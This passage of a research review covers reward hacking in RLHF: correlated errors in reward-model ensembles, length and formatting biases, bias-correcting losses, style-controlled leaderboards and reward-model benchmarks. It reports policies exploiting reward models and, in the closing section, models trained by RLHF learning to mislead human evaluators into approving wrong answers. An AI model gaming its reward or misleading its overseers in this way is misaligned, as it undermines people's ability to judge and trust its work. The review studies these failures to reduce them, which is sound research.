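The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when they ranked 16 new summaries, two models with different pretraining chose the same summary as best only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models that shared their pretraining.

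Models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the same answers. When one 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, the score it gave rose by 2.21 on average. Scores from other models in the same pretraining run rose by 89% of that amount, and scores from models in other runs rose by 76%. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning therefore underestimates how uncertain its scores are.

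The next table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble averages five scores. Each answer was selected from 64 candidates for summarization or 32 for helpfulness.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
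| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining helped in every row. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had a separate language model, PaLM 2, compare the answers. The ensembles also beat single reward models in these comparisons, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on helpfulness under best-of-n.

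Reinforcement learning moved the policies further and exposed more errors. With the smallest reward models on helpfulness, halving the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger T5 model's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained with a single reward model. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with one that did not. Different pretraining therefore reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With bigger reward models, the ensembles with different pretraining showed no such decline, though PaLM 2's evaluations showed more reward hacking than the larger T5 model's did.

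### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the text that the ensembles had failed to prevent. They averaged the scores of the 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining.

Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing a list to about half, compared with about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post, although raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and copying. Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specifics is less likely to contradict its source.

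An exploit that survives an ensemble didn't necessarily begin with the raters. The summaries do exaggerate a preference present in the labels. But lists were no more common overall among chosen answers than rejected ones, so the reward models must have learned to favor them less directly. The numbers disappeared even though no human preference labels were used.

The ensemble's reward models did not always agree. Lists reached about 50% under three of the five models when each was used alone, so a more conservative rule than taking the mean might have limited lists somewhat. The study also relied on automated judges to assess quality and did not establish how much the lists themselves harmed the answers.

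Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate it far from that boundary. Optimization moves the policy far from it, where all the ensemble members may extend the same pattern.

For example, suppose summaries improve with length only up to 30 words, but the training data contain few summaries longer than that. Five reward models learn to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points per word, even past 30 words. A summary with 50 unnecessary words then gets a bonus of between 4 and 6 points from every model. The mean bonus is 5, the worst-case rule still gives 4, and subtracting half the variance gives 4.75. The models' disagreement grows with length, but so slowly that this penalized score keeps rising until the summary is 500 words too long.

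Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can achieve. If J reward models have errors of equal variance s² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

s² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

If the models' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. The expected disagreement among J models is s²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, where s² is the error variance of a single model. It depends only on the part of the error that the models don't share. As ρ approaches 1, the disagreement approaches zero and averaging stops helping.

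Scores alone are not enough to identify the error that all the reward models in an ensemble share, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. Raters' choices have the same ambiguity. Pretraining the models differently can make errors that come from pretraining less correlated, but all the models still learn from the same biased labels.

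Estimating how correlated the reward models' errors are requires an outside measure of quality, and errors in that measure look like errors that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab found in one audit that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, but their outside measure was also a learned model, so the true figure could be higher.

A second audit avoided this problem by using math questions with known answers. Choosing among 32 attempts by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, a difference within the margin of error. The ensemble's average advantage over the five single models was 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The model writing the answers was very weak, so the result provides little evidence about stronger ones.

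Coste and colleagues got a more favorable result: conservative ensembles prevented overoptimization under best-of-n. But their labels were synthetic and came from a gold reward model, so they could not contain a bias shared by human raters. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles help, but their less favorable results on human data are the better guide to the limits of ensembles.

### Tests with a planted bias

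A direct test would plant the same bias in most raters' choices, then compare a flip-correcting loss, a reward-model ensemble and a bias-specific method on the same data. A search for such an experiment from 2025 or 2026 found none. The closest work is by Ferrara and colleagues, who compare their bias-specific method with methods designed for disagreement between raters.

Each UltraFeedback answer ended with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then voted, with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds toward names coded as female and the same toward names coded as Black. With a bias of 1.0, a rater choosing between two otherwise equal answers picks the one with the favored name 73% of the time. Nearly all the raters favored names coded as female, but a third disfavored names coded as Black. The starting policy used each kind of name about equally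 often.

BA-DPO, the bias-specific method, adds a separate term to DPO's margin when only one answer has the named feature:

loss = −log σ(m + θ·[feature in chosen answer − feature in rejected answer]).

Here m is DPO's usual margin and θ is a learned number that absorbs the raters' bias. The developer discards θ after training. The raters' choices can't determine how much of the preference belongs in θ, so the outcome depends on an extra assumption. Ferrara and colleagues start θ at zero and the policy at its original behavior, and in practice training barely changes the policy's use of the feature.

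The table gives the probability of each kind of name after training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

| Method | Female-coded name | Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 52% |
| DPO | 96% | 99% |
| Group-DRO, which gives more weight to poorly fitted groups | 93% | 94% |
| EM-DPO, which looks for types of rater | 92% | 70% |
| BA-DPO, one θ per feature | 55% | 61% |

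An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results for the methods tested on it. Group-DRO can adjust the balance between groups, but this helps little when the groups have the same bias. EM-DPO put at least 54 of the 60 raters into one type, and its apparent success on race came partly from mixing in a policy with the opposite bias. BA-DPO had a large advantage because the researchers told it which features to correct and the simulated raters followed the formula it fits.

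We can use the identification argument to predict how the methods missing from the simulation would do. The simulated votes contain no flips beyond Bradley–Terry randomness, so a flip correction has nothing to fix. If a developer assumed a flip rate of 0.2 anyway, the correction would inflate a bias of 1.0 to about 2.0 for otherwise equal answers. An ensemble trained on these votes should also learn the bias, since it is in every member's training data.

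Two other papers cover parts of the comparison. Duan and colleagues tested label smoothing and an ensemble alongside their Bayesian reward model, but did not plant a shared bias. On RewardBench, a Gemma 2B reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons scored 61.1% with label smoothing and 65.2% as an ensemble. With 400,000 comparisons, label smoothing scored higher, at 70.6% against 67.0% for the ensemble, so neither method was reliably better even on ordinary data. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image generation, found that an AI judge disagreed with people in systematic ways. It compared its debiasing method with label smoothing and two other robust losses, and added a test with randomly corrupted labels because those losses suit random errors.

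Ferrara and colleagues also tested length bias with real raters, using 30,847 judgments from MultiPref. With the small Qwen model, DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens, and Group-DRO lengthened it to 390. Answers averaged 341 tokens under BA-DPO with one shared θ, and 335 when it also adjusted for each rater. Under R-DPO, which applies a fixed length penalty, they averaged 311.

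This test had no planted bias to serve as the truth, so Ferrara and colleagues checked whether each policy's implied reward predicted raters' choices better when one answer was much longer. DPO's implied reward was 12.6 points more accurate on those pairs than on pairs of similar length. The difference was close to zero for BA-DPO, while R-DPO's was 4 points less accurate on the pairs with a much longer answer, which they interpret as a reversed bias toward short answers. With a stronger penalty, R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, from 62% under DPO. Removing one bias can therefore strengthen another, at least with a penalty this heavy.

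Even BA-DPO's result depends on taking the length of the starting policy's answers as the reference point. If those answers were too short, some of the length the method removed was useful.

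## Is a preference for long or polished answers an error?

Longer answers often contain more of what people want, such as reasons, exceptions and worked steps. Raters can also prefer them because detail is easy to see, while correctness takes work to check. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) includes an example of each. When asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the language model chose paper cups and plastic cups before RLHF. After RLHF, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, and it also discussed the other options. Another question was why a person with one eye closed sees nothing on that side instead of black. The trained model gave a longer answer, but it contradicted the question by claiming that the brain interprets the missing input as darkness, and then moved on to depth perception.

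Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reviews four earlier studies. Three found more factual errors later in a text or lower precision in longer texts, and the fourth found no increase in errors in longer descriptions.

A preference for length could therefore reflect taste, misjudgment or both. The reward model can also introduce an error by extending a sound preference for detail too far.

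### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one of them worse, for example by being unhelpful, so nobody chose between them.

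| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

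To get the third row, they grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average reward of the trained and starting policies within each group. On WebGPT the overall gain was 0.82, but the gain among answers of similar length was only 0.02. That second figure is imprecise because few WebGPT answers from the two policies had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as large, 15% of the gain remained among answers of similar length. Stack's share may be higher partly because the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit.

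The win rates are against the starting policy. For the length-only runs, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

which is highest at a target length L of 156, 120 or 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. This crude reward did about as well as the learned one. The judge was a panel of simulated raters built on OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues caution that it may itself favor length.

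A judge's preference for length cannot fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer text than length-only training did, but won less often. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also produced longer answers on these datasets and lowered the win rates to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the policy close to normal writing, so it has to become more descriptive to make its answers longer. If so, some of the added text contained content that the judge valued.

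Much of the extra length seems to have been unnecessary. Rescaling the rewards during WebGPT training cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, yet the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones, even though the judge was suspected of favoring length. On RLCD, the same change cut the average from 94 tokens to 82, but the shorter answers won only 41% of comparisons, so the effect of shortening answers depends on the task.

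Reward models do not favor length in every task either. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on harmlessness comparisons, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because refusals are short. Training a policy with this reward model did not make answers longer.

### Easy examples and balanced data

To find out how the reward models came to depend on length, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the data and tracked the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs where the model confidently agreed with the label, and the shorter one where it confidently disagreed. They infer that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is preferred, may dominate training.

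The pattern is clear, but the causal claim is weaker because a reward model that relied on length for any other reason would produce the same pattern. Training only on low-confidence pairs should have removed the influence of easy pairs, yet the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. It fell further on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31, and accuracy dropped on all three datasets.

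They also tried balancing the data by dropping pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. A second method, random pairing, added comparisons in which a rejected answer to the question asked is labeled better than a preferred answer to a different question. RRM later used a similar idea.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
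| Accuracy, ordinary | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, balanced | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
| Correlation with length, ordinary | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with length, random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The policy trained on the balanced reward wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting policy, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD the length bias remained after balancing, and the balanced policy won only 44%. On WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, which suggests that the ordinary one had learned little besides length. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because the test labels still favored longer answers.

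Random pairing gives the more useful evidence, because it cut the reward models' correlation with length by a third to a half without reducing their accuracy. Much of that correlation was therefore unnecessary for predicting the labels, and that part is a modeling error whether or not raters really prefer longer answers. But better reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Policies trained with random pairing had win rates against ordinary PPO of 49% on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD.

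### How evaluators adjust for style

Evaluators face the same problem when they rank finished models. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, derive AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate from GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons of each model with a baseline on 805 instructions. They fit the judge's choices with

P(model wins) = σ( model term + φ · tanh(d/s) + instruction term ),

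where d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length matters for the model under test. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences count little more than large ones. The model term measures general strength, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The adjusted win rate is what the formula predicts when d is zero. If the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2 and length contributes 0.6, the ordinary win rate is 60% and the adjusted one is 45%. Length is the only feature that the method holds fixed.

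The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When the baseline model was told to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also changed the rankings. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%, while an open Mistral model with long answers fell 8 places.

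Adjusting for length raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues did not remove length effects from the Arena votes, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers more than Arena's users did. It does not show whether the users' own preference was a mistake.

The regression can also wrongly attribute poor quality to length. To test this, Dubois and colleagues truncated most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the failures to shortness. Adding a penalty on φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

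LMSYS, which runs Chatbot Arena, introduced its own adjustment in *Does style matter?* (2024). It ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry regression to users' votes, which gives each model a score. Style control adds four features to that regression: the differences between the two answers in token count, headings, bold phrases and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens matter more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The resulting scores compare models as if their answers were equal on all four features. Unlike the AlpacaEval method, style control uses the same style effects for every model.

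Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. If the units are standard deviations, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. Adding length to the regression reduced the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. Controlling for style left the top model in first place, but GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

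LMSYS warns that the method is observational. Writing out the reasoning for a hard question can make an answer both longer and better, so the regression's estimate of the effect of length may include some of the effect of quality. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone, and LMArena repeats the warning.

The operators vary the adjustment between rankings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they found in August 2025 that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and returned the search ranking to the plain Bradley–Terry model while they studied the difference. In May 2026 they added corrections for two newly observed biases, one toward the answer on the left of the screen and one toward models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Correcting for screen position is safe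 because position cannot make an answer better, but the same regression also corrects for length, which can.

More recent votes correlate strongly with length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes by users who compared answers in the middle of their own conversations. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat from 2nd to 1st.

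Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, they are judging by appearances, since a delay adds nothing to the text. But Scale AI also says that some unmeasured quality of the slower answers could explain the preference.

Developers have a reason to cater to such preferences, whatever their cause. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena disclosed in April 2025 that a Llama 4 entry on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customized to optimize for human preference.

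### When the content stays the same

Comparing versions of one answer is a better test than adjusting votes after the fact. In the rewriting test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a strong reward model's. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward model tended to score them higher. These averages cover five features, so they are only indirect evidence about length.

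Holding content constant is also hard. One of their examples turns a sentence on the benefits of exercise into a wordy one that also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. A reader could prefer the longer version because of that advice.

Other recent studies measure AI judges' preference for longer answers. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every AI judge tested favored the longer answer in pairs of spoken answers that had been rated as ties but differed in length by at least five tokens. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 test comparisons. In 248 of these, GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people chose the concise one. Gemini 2.5 also favored the longer answer more often when it disagreed with people, while Llama 4's disagreements were split almost evenly.

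*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical questions. When the same judge ranked answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after accounting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared. Longer medical answers may well be more complete, so this association does not by itself prove a bias.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) separates looking informative from being correct. The judges compared answers about images, and the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs. Their accuracy was above 65% on the original pairs but fell to slightly above chance when the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time. A judge can therefore look competent on ordinary data largely because informative answers are usually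 better. That pattern no longer holds if optimization teaches a policy to sound informative without being correct.

### When people can check

If a preference comes from misjudgment, it should weaken when raters can check the answers. The closest experiments support the misjudgment account, though they measure trust in an answer rather than preference between two. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people a language model's answers with explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5's multiple-choice answers, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

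Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rate at which a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers chose the length of each explanation, so differences between questions cannot account for the extra confidence. But most participants lacked expertise, and the instructions for the short-answer questions told them not to look anything up.

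Two later experiments also found that explanations persuade more than they inform. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to rely on a model's answers, right or wrong, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer related questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

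Giving people more time to check answers may not help much. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.10 between the time people spent checking a claim and whether they judged it correctly. People presumably spent longer on harder claims, which would hide some of the benefit of extra time. Being able to look facts up doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most errors despite instructions to do so.

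These experiments show that length can mislead people about accuracy. None of them tested whether careful checking changes people's choices between short and long versions of an answer, so they don't show how much of the preference for length in chatbot data would disappear if raters knew which statements were true.

### Separating taste from misjudgment

A direct experiment would use three versions of each answer: a short one, a longer one that makes the same claims, and a longer one that adds useful information. Each version would have a correct form and a form with a planted error. One group of raters would choose quickly, as crowdworkers usually do. Another would have more time, a search engine and a list of the errors that experts had found. The groups should contain different people, because raters who have already chosen may stick with their choice.

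Suppose the padded version of a correct answer beats the short one 62% of the time in the first group and 54% in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates imply reward gaps of 0.49 and 0.16. The difference of 0.33 would be misjudgment, which a developer should remove from the reward. The other 0.16 would be a preference that remains after checking. A correction that aims for zero correlation between length and reward would remove both.

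Even informed raters may undervalue brevity, because they can skim an answer that a user has to read in full. The experiment should therefore also record whether readers can use the answer to solve a new problem, and how long they take.

Measuring the reward model's own error requires a further test, using versions of an answer that range from very short to far longer than anything in the training data. If informed raters' preference peaks at 300 words and the reward model's score is still rising at 1,000, the reward model is wrong beyond 300 words, even if the raters genuinely prefer detail. Raters will also prefer different lengths for a phone number and a study plan, so a single length correction would be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

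## Do more robust reward models produce better language models?

Researchers usually test a robust method by how often its reward model picks the better of two prewritten answers. Good results on this test don't guarantee a good policy, because the reward model also has to score the policy's own answers, which drift during training toward whatever scores high.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Their reward models for relevance ranged in accuracy from 49% to 69%, those for factuality from 64% to 77%, and those for completeness from 44% to 70%. For all three qualities and at all three sizes, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best language models after PPO.

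They suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but their measurements don't show a single mechanism. The reward model that produced the best small policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate reward model for relevance, higher and steadier rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness.

The evidence for the paradox is also weak. The policies were scored by three other reward models with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the best reward models being tested. Chance may also explain some of the result. If 20 reward models produced equally good policies apart from luck, the most accurate one would produce the top-scoring policy only one time in 20.

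### Spread among the policy's answers

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a better-supported reason why accuracy is not enough. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an answer more likely when its reward is above the average for the policy's current answers. In the simplest case, where each answer y has its own adjustable parameter, that parameter changes at the rate

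π(y) · [r(y) − average r].

If the policy's likely answers all have nearly the same reward, this rate is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

For example, suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
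| Poor | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B gets one wrong. But true quality initially rises 40 times as fast with model B, because it scores the good answer 0.60 above the average, compared with only 0.01 for model A. A KL penalty also makes the final policies differ. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the exact solution has an average quality of 0.53 under model A and almost 1.00 under model B.

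Multiplying model A's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale. On that scale, a low spread means that a reward model separates some answers well, but not the ones this policy gives. For instance, it might score sensible text far above gibberish that the policy never writes. A policy that writes both could learn quickly from the same reward model.

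Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average variance of the reward)^(−1/3),

where the variance is measured over the starting policy's answers. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The theorem covers both the learned reward and the true one, and assumes very small training steps and exact gradients. For policies with a separate parameter for each answer, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can still teach quickly if it gives one very good answer a much higher score than everything else.

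They tested the theory on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, with ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and existing UltraFeedback answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of these six and ArmoRM.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
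|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation means little, because there were only six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

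These results concern the speed of early training. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. In a separate test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every starting policy, but not the largest rise in true reward, because it was inaccurate. High variance therefore helps a policy learn quickly, whether it is learning to write better answers or to exploit errors. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

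Differences in reward scale complicate comparisons between robust losses. Label smoothing shrinks reward gaps and robust DPO's correction widens them, so with a fixed number of training steps and a fixed KL weight, one loss may produce a better policy simply because its rewards are larger. Putting the rewards on a common scale before training the policy would remove much of this effect.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

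Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to predict how well reward models perform in use better than earlier benchmarks did. It contains 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most sections, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Another section has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring "red" to "green". This is a useful check for reward hacking because a policy can exploit an arbitrary preference between equally good answers.

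Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance under best-of-16 sampling. It predicted PPO results much less well. In 17 PPO experiments, low scores were somewhat predictive of poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in PPO because they came from a different line of models than the policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for a policy built on Tulu 3, although both descend from the same base model.

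Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO experiment, which suits a developer who can recognize when to stop training. But a policy that peaks and then collapses gets the same result as one that reaches the same peak and stays there. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about which reward models resist overoptimization.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse in a study of generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Each then supplied the reward for training a separate Qwen3 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

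Their explanation is that a reward model can make the right choice for the wrong reason. In their example, a user froze during a presentation. The better answer is sympathetic and also contains a bulleted list, but the reward model chooses it because lists are easy to scan. On HelpSteer3, the reasons for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

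Accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the average quality of the trained policies, while the share of comparisons in which the reward model made the right choice for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a handful of reward models, so the one collapse could account for much of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and checked the reasons against them, so the second measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini.

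Benchmarks of personal preferences predict downstream performance even less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three of them. The best had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and the other two had correlations of 0.14 or lower.

Tests of style can reveal differences that don't show up in overall accuracy. Hong and colleagues' regularization left overall accuracy almost unchanged on RM-Bench, which they describe as a better guide to actual use than the original RewardBench, but raised accuracy on questions with misleading style. A policy trained on a regularized reward model wrote answers about 40% shorter than one trained on the ordinary model and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. This is one of the clearer cases where a more robust reward model changed the policy as intended.

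### Repeated rounds of feedback

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Developers can respond by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models that mostly had 70 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled answers to 1,000 instructions.

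In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the score stayed positive even at high divergence by the fourth round. Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

Pooling also increased the number of comparisons by the last round from 1,000 to about 4,000. When Wolf and colleagues drew a sample of constant size from all the rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the latest round alone. The amount of data therefore seems to have mattered more than the mix of rounds. To measure the value of repeated rounds separately, researchers could collect all 4,000 comparisons from the original policy and train once.

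Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help when developers kept retraining on new labels. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds by averaging either their scores or their weights. Neither method clearly beat using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came closer to the results from pooled data.

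Restarting from the original policy each round was the safest choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, a policy that had overoptimized did not recover, even after the reward model improved. Starting from a blend of the earlier policies' weights allowed gradual recovery on average, but not in the worst cases.

The gold model labeled every round, and its labels had no bias for the policy to exploit. If human raters shared a bias, pooling more rounds of their labels would not remove it.

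### Who judges the trained policy

When raters share a bias, they may also approve of the policy trained on their feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a Llama 2 7B model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

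For the reading task, the researchers trained policies with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

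Training barely improved correctness, but people approved of more answers. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
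| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
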